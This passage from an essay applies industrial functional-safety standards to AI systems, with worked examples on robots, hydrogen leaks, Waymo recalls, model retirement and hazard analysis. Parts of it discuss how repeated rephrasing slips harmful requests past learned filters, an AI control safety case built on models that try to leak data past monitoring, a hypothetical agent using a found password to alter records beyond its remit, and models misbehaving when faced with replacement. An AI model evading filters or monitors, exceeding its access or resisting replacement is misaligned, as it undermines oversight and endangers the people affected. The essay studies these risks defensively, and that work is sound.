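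If IEC keeps the wording of the 2025 draft and publishes in early 2027, as expected, the third edition could admit class II on condition that companies follow a specification that is still in draft. Companies could work from the drafts, but an assessor would have no final text to check them against. A plant owner who wants to use a learned component soon therefore has a practical reason to keep it outside the safety function.

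### Putting a conventional guard around the AI

TR 5469 recommends using an architecture that stays safe despite a failure, rather than merely improving the AI. It suggests three designs, which engineers can combine.

In one design, which engineers sometimes call a safety cage, a supervisor restricts the AI to a safe range. For example, the AI may choose any pump speed, but a conventional controller caps every command at a fixed maximum. If the limits are too tight, the limiter determines how the system behaves and the AI adds nothing. Limiting commands is not enough when the equipment responds slowly. A heated vessel may keep getting hotter for minutes after the heater switches off, so the supervisor has to use the predicted temperature as well as the current one. For more complicated equipment, engineers can use barrier functions, a mathematical method for identifying the states from which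 the system can still be kept safe.

Another design has a monitor that switches from the AI to a simpler backup or turns the power off. The monitor may look for inputs unlike the training data, or for dangerous outputs. It has to switch while the backup can still reach a safe state. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a monitor for cars, which would detect when a learned component gives a wrong answer without any sign of trouble and trigger the safe state. Under ISO 26262, the monitor would then carry the safety requirement in place of the AI. This division is sensible, but if the monitor has to recognise a missed pedestrian, it needs to detect pedestrians itself and so faces the same difficulty as the AI.

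The remaining design uses several AI components and a voter. If three components propose speeds of 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0 metres per second, the voter can take the middle value and ignore the outlier. Voting does not help if all three make the same mistake, as two pedestrian detectors with similar training data may do. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity, such as different development teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. Different labelling rules could help with the wheelchair users whom one set of instructions left out. Voting is much harder when the outputs are text, because two correct answers may share few words, and the voter might need another language model to compare them.

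Engineers can also use a person as the supervisor, but this may not reduce the risk enough and can even increase it. In an example from the report, a driver does not notice black ice, cannot understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

### A robot that must stop in time

Suppose a learned planner steers a mobile robot through a warehouse at up to 1.5 metres per second. A separate safety controller reads a laser scanner and a wheel-speed sensor, and it can cut the drive power and apply the brakes. The safe state is standing still. The trip condition is that the nearest object in the robot's path is closer than

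d = vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a) + m.

Here v is the robot's speed, t the time before the brakes act, a the braking deceleration, u the speed of a person walking towards the robot, and m a margin for measurement errors. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the third gives the distance the person covers in that time.

With t = 0.2 seconds, a = 3 metres per second squared, u = 1.6 metres per second and m = 0.2 metres, the limit at full speed is

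0.30 + 0.375 + 1.12 + 0.2 ≈ 2.0 metres.

At 0.5 metres per second, the minimum distance falls to about 0.93 metres. The planner can therefore bring the robot closer to people if it slows the robot first. A fixed limit of 2 metres would prevent this.

The safety controller stops the robot for any object, so it does not need to recognize people. A technician can test it by placing a post in the robot's path and measuring where the robot stops. Developers can retrain the planner every night without repeating this test, as long as the robot, its load and the floor stay the same and the planner cannot change the limit or block the brakes.

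The guard's formula requires 0.52 metres of clear space even when the robot is crawling, so the robot could never reach its charging station without an exception. Somebody has to authorise that exception and make sure that nobody can step into the gap. The engineers must also revise the guard when the robot changes. If the owner raises the top speed to 2.5 metres per second, the required distance becomes 3.4 metres, and a controller that still trips at 2 metres brakes too late. TR 5469 describes the same mistake with a learned model that determines how close an operator may come to a machine. When someone speeds up the machine, the model's inputs look normal but its outputs are wrong. An engineer can at least see which number to change in a written formula.

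The scanner also protects people only from collisions. If the robot has an arm, the planner might make it throw a box at someone standing 5 metres away, and the scanner would not detect the danger. The language model in the plant could keep the pressure below its limit but raise and lower it thousands of times until the metal cracks. Someone has to identify each such hazard and decide whether it needs its own guard, so leaving the AI outside the safety function does not make the hazard analysis easier.

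### Is a leak forecast really at level D?

Flehmig and colleagues give an example of an AI system that they place at level D. When a ship takes on compressed hydrogen, gas may leak into the closed space around the tank connections. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. At that concentration, an emergency shutdown based on conventional logic closes the valves and stops the pumps. Operators would like to act earlier because a shutdown is costly and disruptive, but sensors measure only the current concentration, and a detailed simulation takes hours.

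The AI system estimates the size of the leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty. One component checks the incoming data, another monitors the AI, and an operator can overrule the result. In tests, the average error of the forecast concentration was somewhat less than twice the precision of the sensors. The data came from experiments in an open-ended channel because Flehmig and colleagues knew of no open dataset from inside a ship. The result therefore does not yet show how well the forecast would work on board.

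Flehmig and colleagues argue that the system is at level D because the shutdown works independently of the AI, even though both may read the same sensors. But the forecast is meant to let operators prevent some shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system must act. An operator who sees a reassuring forecast may also wait before pressing the manual shutdown button. On a strict reading, the system is at level C, where a learned model would have to meet additional requirements and could not continue learning during operation.

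This reading would exclude almost any AI that controls equipment from level D, because a bad controller makes its guard act more often. It seems reasonable to allow level D if the engineers give the AI no credit for good behaviour when they set the guard's target, and instead assume that it constantly drives the equipment towards danger. Even then, an accident can happen only after the guard has failed, so if the owner repairs the guard after each accident, accidents happen at most as often as the guard fails. A guard that fails dangerously once in 1,000 years would allow at most about one accident in that time, however badly the AI performs. For the leak forecast, the engineers would set the shutdown's target as if the forecast did not exist and would not count on the manual button. An assessor could check both conditions without examining the AI, though this works only for hazards that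 the guard covers.

### When a guard works and when it fails

With both the robot and the hydrogen system, the harm is physical and follows from a quantity that a sensor can measure. The equipment also has a safe state, and the guard has time to bring it there.

Some physical systems have no simple safe state. Stopping a robot is dangerous if it is holding a patient or carrying a ladle of molten metal over people. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorisation triggers the correct response. For the robot carrying the ladle, the approved exit might be to finish the movement slowly and set the ladle down. The guard then needs its own working controller, which costs more than a brake.

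Language models can cause harm that no sensor measures. When a model advises patients on drug doses, "take two tablets" can be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so a device that inspects only the text has no measurement to compare with a limit. If the model writes faulty code, the harm may occur months later in another company's product. A closed test environment protects the computer on which the model works, but not the customer who later installs the code. TR 5469 follows IEC 61508 in defining harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. This definition covers harm from a wrong dose, but not harm such as a ruined reputation.

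Refusing to answer is a safe state for a chatbot when somebody asks how to make a poison, but when somebody describes chest pain and asks what to do, refusing could be worse than giving an imperfect answer. A fixed message with an emergency telephone number would be a better backup, though the system would first have to recognise the emergency.

Being able to measure the hazard matters more here than whether the harm is physical. An AI agent that pays a company's bills can cause only financial loss, but a conventional program can still block any payment above £500 and stop all payments after £2,000 in a day. In the safe state, the money stays in the account until a person looks at the request. The agent could still pay four fraudulent bills of £500, so the daily limit should be a loss the company can tolerate. Engineers can build this kind of guard wherever the AI has to act through a narrow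 interface that exposes a number or a permission.

The order of priority in the IEC 61508 series also applies to such agents. Engineers should prefer an inherently safe design to guards, and guards to information for users. An agent that only needs to read invoices should have no access to the bank account, which removes the need for a payment limit.

### Filters on language models

Many systems built on language models have a filter that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what looks harmful. Some filters apply fixed rules, such as blocking any answer that contains a customer's account number. Engineers can specify and test such a rule as they would a pressure limit. But a list of forbidden words will block a chemistry teacher's question and miss a dangerous request phrased differently. Filters that classify text by its meaning are usually learned models themselves.

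A filter can serve as a guard even if it is a learned model. TR 5469 allows engineers to build a monitor with AI if they can justify the choice, taking into account the monitor's independence from the main system. It also lists questions for the designers of any monitor: which faults it should detect, how these show up during operation, how well it performs compared with other monitors, and what happens after it detects a fault. The designers of a filter for requests about explosives could answer most of these well. The filter has a narrow task, so they can label test cases and measure how many it misses. This gives it a better chance of reaching class II than the general-purpose model behind it.

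Independence is harder to show. Developers may train a filter on the outputs of the model it supervises, or build both from the same base model, and either choice can give them the same blind spots. TR 5469 also warns that inputs designed to fool one model often also fool models with a different structure. A request that tricks the main model may therefore get past the filter too. Several learned filters may also help less than one would expect from their separate error rates.

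Deliberate attacks also make an average error rate misleading. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, and a user tries 300 differently worded versions. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Blocking the user after ten detected attempts would reduce this to roughly 10%, if the user cannot open new accounts. The ten-attempt cap is a conventional limit on something measurable, but it still relies on the learned filter to recognise the attempts.

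How much a filter can contribute depends on what protection remains if it fails. Level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A learned filter on the commands of the plant's language model fits, because the conventional shutdown still acts if the filter misses a dangerous command. A chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon often has no other protection if its filter fails. The filter's failure is then critical, and by the logic of TR 5469 its developers would need the evidence required for a learned component at level A1.

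## Operation, modification and decommissioning

A guard that passed every test at startup protects people only while somebody keeps testing it and the equipment it guards behaves as the designers assumed. IEC 61508 has three phases after handover: operation and maintenance, modification, and decommissioning. Most of the duties in these phases belong to the plant owner, who may no longer be in contact with the engineers who designed the system.

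### Tests and records

The tank's shutdown function is allowed to fail in at most one of 200 demands, or 0.5%. Suppose it fails dangerously once in 125 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. A failure then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the function is unavailable 0.4% of the time and meets its target. If a manager saves money by testing every two years instead, the function is unavailable 0.8% of the time and misses its target, even though the equipment hasn't changed. A change to the test interval therefore needs as much scrutiny as a change to the equipment, such as a new valve.

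Technicians log tests and faults, and operators log every real demand on the function, so the owner can check the designers' assumption that the pressure rises dangerously once a decade. If operators log three such rises in five years, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because at the assumed rate there is only about a 1.4% chance of three or more. At the observed rate, a tank whose shutdown function only just meets its target would burst six times as often as the owner can accept. Somebody has to compare the logged demands with the assumed rate, because a technician who only checks that the valve closes will not notice the difference.

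### From a request to a new validation

Suppose the owner wants to run the tank at a higher pressure and move the shutdown limit from 2.6 to 2.8 bar. A plant manager submits a request that describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it could affect. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis that covers every safety function the change might affect, any other changes under way, and the risk while the work is in progress. A person with the authority to approve modifications decides based on that analysis.

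If the change affects functional safety, the team returns to the earliest lifecycle phase affected and repeats all the later ones. Here that phase is the hazard analysis, because the vessel may not be strong enough for 2.8 bar. Replacing a worn valve with an identical one needs only a repair record and a test. A different make of valve might close more slowly, so engineers would have to return to the design of the shutdown system. The IEC's 2025 draft includes an example flow chart of this procedure and two for operation and maintenance.

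HSE's incident figures are a good reason for this formality, since the primary cause of seven of the 34 incidents was a change made after the system was running.

### What the car standards add

A plant owner can inspect the tank, but a carmaker's products are in its customers' hands. Part 7 of ISO 26262 therefore requires the manufacturer to prepare repair instructions for workshops and information for drivers, and to monitor cars in use for safety-related faults. For example, a mechanic who replaces a windscreen may need instructions to recalibrate the camera behind it. The manufacturer must also appoint people with responsibility and authority for functional safety after production begins, so that the duty continues after the development team disbands.

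ISO 21448's operation clause extends this monitoring to cars without faults. If a newly discovered triggering condition makes the risk unreasonable, the manufacturer must act and may restrict the function while engineers work on a permanent solution.

### What can change an AI system's behaviour

The modification procedure begins with a request, so it works best when behaviour changes only because somebody decides to change it. In the example from the discussion of supply chains, a software company adapts a developer's language model, and an ambulance service uses it to rank emergency calls. That system's behaviour can change in several other ways.

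| Change | Example | Who could know first | Does the rule call for an impact analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in the world | A new illness brings calls about unfamiliar symptoms | Dispatchers, if they keep records | Only once monitoring reveals a problem |
| Retraining | The software company trains the model on last year's calls | Software company | Yes |
| New model version behind the same interface | The developer replaces the hosted model | Developer | Yes, but the software company has to find out about it |
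| New prompt | An employee rewrites the model's standing instructions | The employee | Yes, though it may pass for routine editing |
| New tool | The model gains the ability to send out ambulances | Software company | Yes, starting with the hazard analysis |

Drift is the hardest to catch because nobody submits a request. Suppose the service receives 50 urgent calls a day and the share the model misses rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Dispatchers who review the non-urgent calls would find about seven misses in two weeks instead of fewer than one. The increase is easy to notice if they record their corrections and somebody counts them, but not if each dispatcher fixes the ranking without recording it.

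Retraining on recent calls to correct drift can introduce a new problem. The introduction to TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) describes how repeated reinforcement with common cases can steer a model away from rare but critical ones. A year of ordinary calls could make the model better on average but worse at recognising a rare poisoning. The EU's AI Act allows some learning after release without a new conformity assessment if the company defined the changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This suits a narrow adjustment, such as learning new street names, but a company could hardly predict everything a language model will learn from a year of calls.

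A prompt is easy to overlook because it is ordinary text that a manager can edit without a programmer, but it determines what the system does. The software company should therefore give each prompt a version number, restrict who may change it and rerun the tests after each change. Adding a tool requires repeating the hazard analysis as well as the tests. Before the model could send out ambulances, a wrong ranking delayed help until a dispatcher noticed. Now it can leave a district without a vehicle, a hazard the original analysis did not cover.

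### Revalidating one requirement

Engineers can often limit retesting after a change to conventional software. The software part of IEC 61508 highly recommends an impact analysis and fresh verification of the changed module at every SIL, but it highly recommends revalidating the complete system only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The lighter recommendation at lower SILs makes sense if engineers can trace which other modules depend on the changed one.

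Retraining can alter every weight in a model, so this tracing does not usefully limit what has to be rechecked. If the software company retrains the model to recognise strokes, it has to check chest pain, burns and everything else again. This may take less time than it sounds. With 200 requirements and 3,000 recorded calls for each, the company has 600,000 calls to rerun, which takes less than two hours at one second per call on 100 parallel copies of the model. Testing on new calls that the developers have never seen is much more expensive, but without it the company learns only how the model handles old problems. The company should also compare the two versions call by call. Each might miss three calls in 3,000, but if the new version misses different ones, it has new weaknesses that the total does not reveal.

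A safer option is to make the change outside the model by adding a conventional rule that marks every call mentioning a drooping face as urgent. The rule can raise a call's priority but never lower it, so it cannot cause the system to miss an urgent call it previously caught. Engineers can revalidate that requirement almost in isolation. They still have to check how many more calls will be marked urgent, because too many would delay help for everyone.

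### A prediction update and a school bus

Changing one part of a system can cause problems elsewhere. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes an example. Waymo's driverless taxis had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

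Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to install a fix outside the normal release schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had the fix by 17 November, and a more senior Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

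An impact analysis would ideally have identified every feature that relies on those predictions, including the bus feature. This is easier to see in hindsight, because a large driving system may have hundreds of features that use the same predictions, and a test of the prediction software alone could have shown an improvement.

The fix may also have been incomplete. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Some of these incidents may have had other causes. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had earlier asked Waymo about a letter citing 19 incidents in Austin. She asked whether the company had stopped operating at certain times, as requested, and whether it would file a recall for any fix. Stopping at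 those times would have protected children even if the engineers had not found the right cause.

### Rules for vehicle software updates

UN Regulation No. 156 turns part of the modification procedure into law. The EU has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. Before each update, it must determine and record whether the new software affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval or anything else needed for safe operation. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. It must also tell the vehicle's user about the update and make sure a failed installation leaves the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state.

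The regulation still relies on the manufacturer to recognise the consequences of its own change. An engineer who believed that the prediction update only improved accuracy might in good faith have recorded it as harmless.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes mainly when it finds a defect. A correction sent over the air can count as a recall. California also requires permits for driverless cars, and two agencies share the work. After the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo in November 2025, the company still needed approval for an updated passenger safety plan. It applied in *Advice Letter 0004*, and the state's public utilities commission, CPUC (2026), approved the plan, effective 14 August 2026. California thus treats a larger domain somewhat as IEC treats a modification, in that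 the company makes a request and someone else authorises it.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

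On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A passenger quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) recalled the car swerving around huge trucks and speeding away from the police, and said they "felt utterly helpless".

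The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help. It started installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June. According to press reports, passenger trips gradually returned in late July.

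The cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

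On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways and called its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

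Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy by 30 November, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished installing a fix for this problem on 6 November.

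Some of the operation phase worked well. Waymo's committee met the day after each of the incidents of 19 April and 18 May, and restricted freeway driving both times. Because the company owns the whole fleet, it could update every car in two weeks without tracing owners. It used the same kind of restriction in its 2026 recall over flooded roads, and NHTSA recorded the tighter weather limits as an interim remedy. Narrowing the operating conditions is often the best first response because it does not depend on understanding the cause.

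Revalidation was the weak step. The software had passed whatever tests Waymo required before the cars returned, yet the cars entered closed lanes again within months. Construction crews can close a road with cones, signs, trucks, patrol cars or a mix of these, so a fix that handles the closures seen in May may fail on a different arrangement. In ISO 21448's terms, the company had moved some scenarios out of the known hazardous area without showing that few enough unknown ones remained. In both the school bus problem and the May incidents, the cars acted on one sensible priority at the expense of a more important one, and better cameras alone would not correct that.

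The case also shows the value of a regulator that can restrict operations. Both of Waymo's committees belong to a company that earns money from freeway trips, while the DMV earns nothing from them. New California regulations also let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, as Sierra Daily News reports. This could help at an accident or fire, when somebody has time to issue the notice, but when a patrol car is slowing freeway traffic, the cars behind it must still react by themselves.

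### What the crash comparison covers

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safe in ordinary city driving. Its safety page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

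These figures are not enough to judge whether the cars should have been on freeways. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says that the software keeps changing, so miles driven by earlier versions are weaker evidence about the current one. The mileage data also end in June, before the autumn incidents.

Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. But if one in five such incidents led to a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11. A road worker has good reason to object to a car driving at speed among the cones, however safe the same fleet has been on city streets. The DMV's decision and Waymo's statistics could therefore both be right.

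### Taking a system out of service

Decommissioning also begins with an authorised request and an impact analysis. When a plant owner retires the gas tank, engineers update the hazard analysis to cover the dismantling itself. The shutdown function may have to stay active until all the gas is gone. Engineers also check nearby equipment, since another vessel might share the tank's vent pipe or pressure sensor. Contractors then dismantle the tank under a written plan, which removes the hazard.

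ISO 26262 requires car manufacturers to provide decommissioning instructions, because the person who dismantles a car may never have dealt with the company that made it. An undeployed airbag can still injure a scrapyard worker after 15 years.

A developer can withdraw a hosted AI model by switching off access to it. The impact analysis would then mainly cover the people who depend on the model, who correspond to the neighbouring equipment at the plant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. For the call-sorting system, collecting 3,000 new urgent calls at 50 a day would take all 60 days. The software company would have no time left to correct problems found in testing, unless it relied on recorded calls or the service's dispatchers went back to ranking calls by hand, which they can do only if they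 have kept in practice.

Members of the public have had less protection. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT about two weeks later, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On a service of that size, 0.1% can be hundreds of thousands of people. A proper impact analysis would have considered how those people used the model and which of them might be harmed by losing it, as well as how many there were. OpenAI also had safety reasons to retire a model known for flattering its users, so longer notice would not necessarily have been better for everyone.

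In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retirement and recording any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models and tests in which some models misbehaved when faced with replacement. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, which helps if a replacement turns out to be worse. The company must also keep protecting the stored weights from theft, so some duties of the operation phase continue after a model is retired.

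If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer take the model out of service. It can delete its own copy, issue a warning and release a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the original can keep using and sharing it. A carmaker can find most owners through vehicle registrations, whereas a developer may not know who has its model. The developer therefore has to do the impact analysis for decommissioning before publication and assume that some copies will remain in use indefinitely.

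Open weights also let users who depend on a model keep the exact version they validated. If an ambulance service has its own copy, no developer can replace it overnight. But the service or its software company then has to maintain the model, watch for drift and decide when it is no longer safe to use, because nobody else can switch it off.

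## Hazard analysis for AI models without a fixed purpose

Every step after release, from routine tests to retirement, relies on the hazard analysis done at the start of the lifecycle. For example, an engineer checking whether a change is safe needs a list of the hazards it might affect. It is unclear what that list should contain for a language model that thousands of companies use for different purposes. One way to find out is to try the early phases of the lifecycle on an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software tools. The analysis can start with a single deployment and then cover the underlying model.

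### A maintenance agent in a chemical plant

Suppose the owner of the pressure tank uses an agent to schedule maintenance. The agent reads work orders, equipment records and staff rosters, and publishes a weekly schedule. It cannot operate valves or issue the permits technicians need to start a job. The scope is therefore easy to define, because it covers everything between a work order and a published schedule at one site.

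The analysts then ask maintenance staff what harm a bad schedule could cause. The agent might put off a safety test too long. It might send a technician to open a pipe that nobody has drained. It might take two protective devices out of service at once, for example by scheduling a repair of the relief valve during a test of the shutdown function.

The analysts can put numbers on some of these hazards. The shutdown function fails dangerously once in 125 years on average and is allowed to be unavailable at most 0.5% of the time. If T is the number of years between tests, the function is unavailable for a fraction T ÷ (2 × 125) of the time, so T can be at most 1.25. The agent may therefore delay an annual test by at most three months.

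The overlapping jobs are more serious. The pressure rises dangerously about 0.1 times a year. If both devices are out of service for an eight-hour shift, nothing stops such a rise, and the chance of a burst during the shift is

0.1 × 8 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁵.

One such shift a year would produce 18 times as many bursts as the owner tolerates, and technicians would be standing next to the tank at the time.

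To estimate exposure, the analysts look up how often the two jobs fall due in the same week. If this happens twice a year and the owner allots this hazard a tenth of the tolerable burst rate, the jobs may overlap only once in about 180 years, or in one of about 365 such weeks. By the rule of three, the agent would have to plan about 1,100 realistic simulated weeks of this kind without the mistake to support a claim that it meets this limit. That is feasible, though the test would have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

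In the allocation phase, the owner has a better option: a short conventional program that rejects any schedule that takes both devices out of service together. Even if the agent made this mistake at every opportunity, the program could meet the target by letting it through no more than once in 180 years, which corresponds to SIL 2. No such rule exists for other hazards. For example, a technician may have noted that a valve "sticks when it's cold", and the agent may schedule the valve's only test for July. A human planner has to catch that and needs enough time to read the schedule properly.

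### What stays empty for the model itself

The developer of the underlying model cannot complete the same steps.

| Step | Maintenance agent at one plant | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | From work order to published schedule | Any task that customers choose, with tools the developer may not know about |
| Hazard list | Overlapping jobs, late tests, undrained pipes | A few severe harms that depend little on the setting, such as help with making weapons |
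| Exposure | Two risky weeks a year | Unknown, and changes as customers find new uses |
| Tolerable risk | A share of 5 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year | No agreed figure or unit |
| Allocation | Checking program, permit issuer, planner | The developer's own staff and safeguards, but no one at the customer's site |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and finds similar gaps. Standards ask an organisation to state the intended use and its own role, such as producer or customer. But one company may both develop a model and sell services based on it, and a customer who retrains the model becomes a kind of producer. There is also no standard way to list a system's dependencies and who is responsible at each connection.

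A risk limit needs a unit, such as an hour or a year of operation. American aviation rules limit the most serious failures to one in a billion flight hours, and Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. A model has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour, because one hour of its work may produce a poem and the next a drug dosage. A limit per calendar year avoids this problem, but if use of the model grows tenfold, each use has to become ten times safer to stay within the limit.

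The developer's short list and the plant's long one also leave out different hazards. No developer would think of this particular relief valve, and the plant's analysts might not consider that an agent under pressure to finish a task could use a password it finds in an old file to change records it was not supposed to touch. Each side needs to see the other's list, which is hard to arrange when the developer has thousands of customers.

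### Adapting established risk management

Some researchers think these gaps call for adapting risk management to AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on methods from aviation and nuclear power. In this framework, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage. It then chooses a measure of danger, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skills, and a measure of protection, such as how often its safeguards can be bypassed. Once the danger score reaches a set threshold, the protection must reach a matching one. If it cannot, development must stop until it can.

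The three quantities are connected by the same kind of arithmetic as for the tank, with attempted attacks in place of pressure rises. Suppose ten criminal groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and its help would give each a 2% chance of success. Without safeguards, they would succeed about 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 times a year. To reduce this to 0.01, the safeguards must stop 95% of the groups. If a better model raises each group's chance to 4%, the safeguards must stop 97.5%.

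Campos and colleagues also divide up the work within the company. A senior manager owns each risk and makes the decisions, a chief risk officer who owns none of the risks challenges them, and independent auditors check the whole process. Most of the analysis is done before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. For dividing work between companies, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on a task if it has enough information and ability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the chain. The model's developer would then test whether the model can help with weapons, and the plant owner would look for overlapping jobs. This is a sensible default, but a task can be left undone if each organisation believes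 that another is better informed.

Others have adapted the safety case. Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, consider a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. Their argument does not assume the agent is trustworthy. A team of testers builds models that try to leak data, and the company uses them to estimate whether its monitoring would stop a real attempt.

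The main weakness of this approach is that some of its numbers are poor. Engineers have failure records for relief valves, although the published figures vary widely, but the number of criminal groups and their chances of success are expert guesses. If there are 30 groups instead of 10, the risk triples. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that connecting a test score to a probability of harm remains difficult. They add that in early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that could give strong assurance about a large language model with dangerous capabilities.

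In practice, companies have mostly left out the probabilities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, which makes it hard to justify any particular amount of protection. Many also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If a company accepts a 10% increase in risk with each new model, the risk more than doubles after eight models.

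These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but not to avoid stating one. Campos and colleagues point out that by releasing a model with certain safeguards, a developer has already accepted some level of risk, though outsiders cannot tell what that level is. They would prefer regulators to set the risk tolerance, as in aviation. Until regulators do, an explicit guess at least gives critics a figure to challenge.

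### Assessing only a defined use

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has argued that assessors need to know what a system is for before they can judge its safety. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she proposed applying the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving, to AI more generally. In this view, a model's test score does not establish a hazard, because the same behaviour can be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. An agent that books two events at the same time causes annoyance if it schedules meeting rooms, but it could kill someone if it schedules work at a plant and no checking program rejects the schedule.

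The cascading effects that Neumann and Singh describe give some support to Khlaaf's position, since tests of the model alone miss them. But Neumann and Singh would keep those tests, whereas Khlaaf's position, read strictly, implies that such tests can establish little about safety.

Hazard analysis that strictly requires a defined use is poorly suited to harms that don't depend on an approved use. Someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore the stated domain, and some harm can occur before the model has any customers. Waiting for a defined use would also leave thousands of customers to discover the same weaknesses separately, with less information than the developer has.

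Defenders of this view could reply that the developer's own laboratory is a defined use. The developer knows which staff, tools and networks are involved, so it can write down a scope and a hazard list for its own tests. The safety case by Korbak and colleagues works this way, covering one agent in one company and one kind of harm. The reply is convincing for internal tests, but it does not help with misuse after release, where the developer still needs to estimate what the model would let a stranger do.

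### Analysing control instead of component failures

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has criticised traditional safety engineering for treating accidents mainly as chains of failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argued that many accidents happen even though every component works as designed, because the people, software and organisations involved do not keep the system within safe limits. Roel Dobbe applied this argument to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Changing only the model cannot prevent harm that arises from how people and institutions use it.

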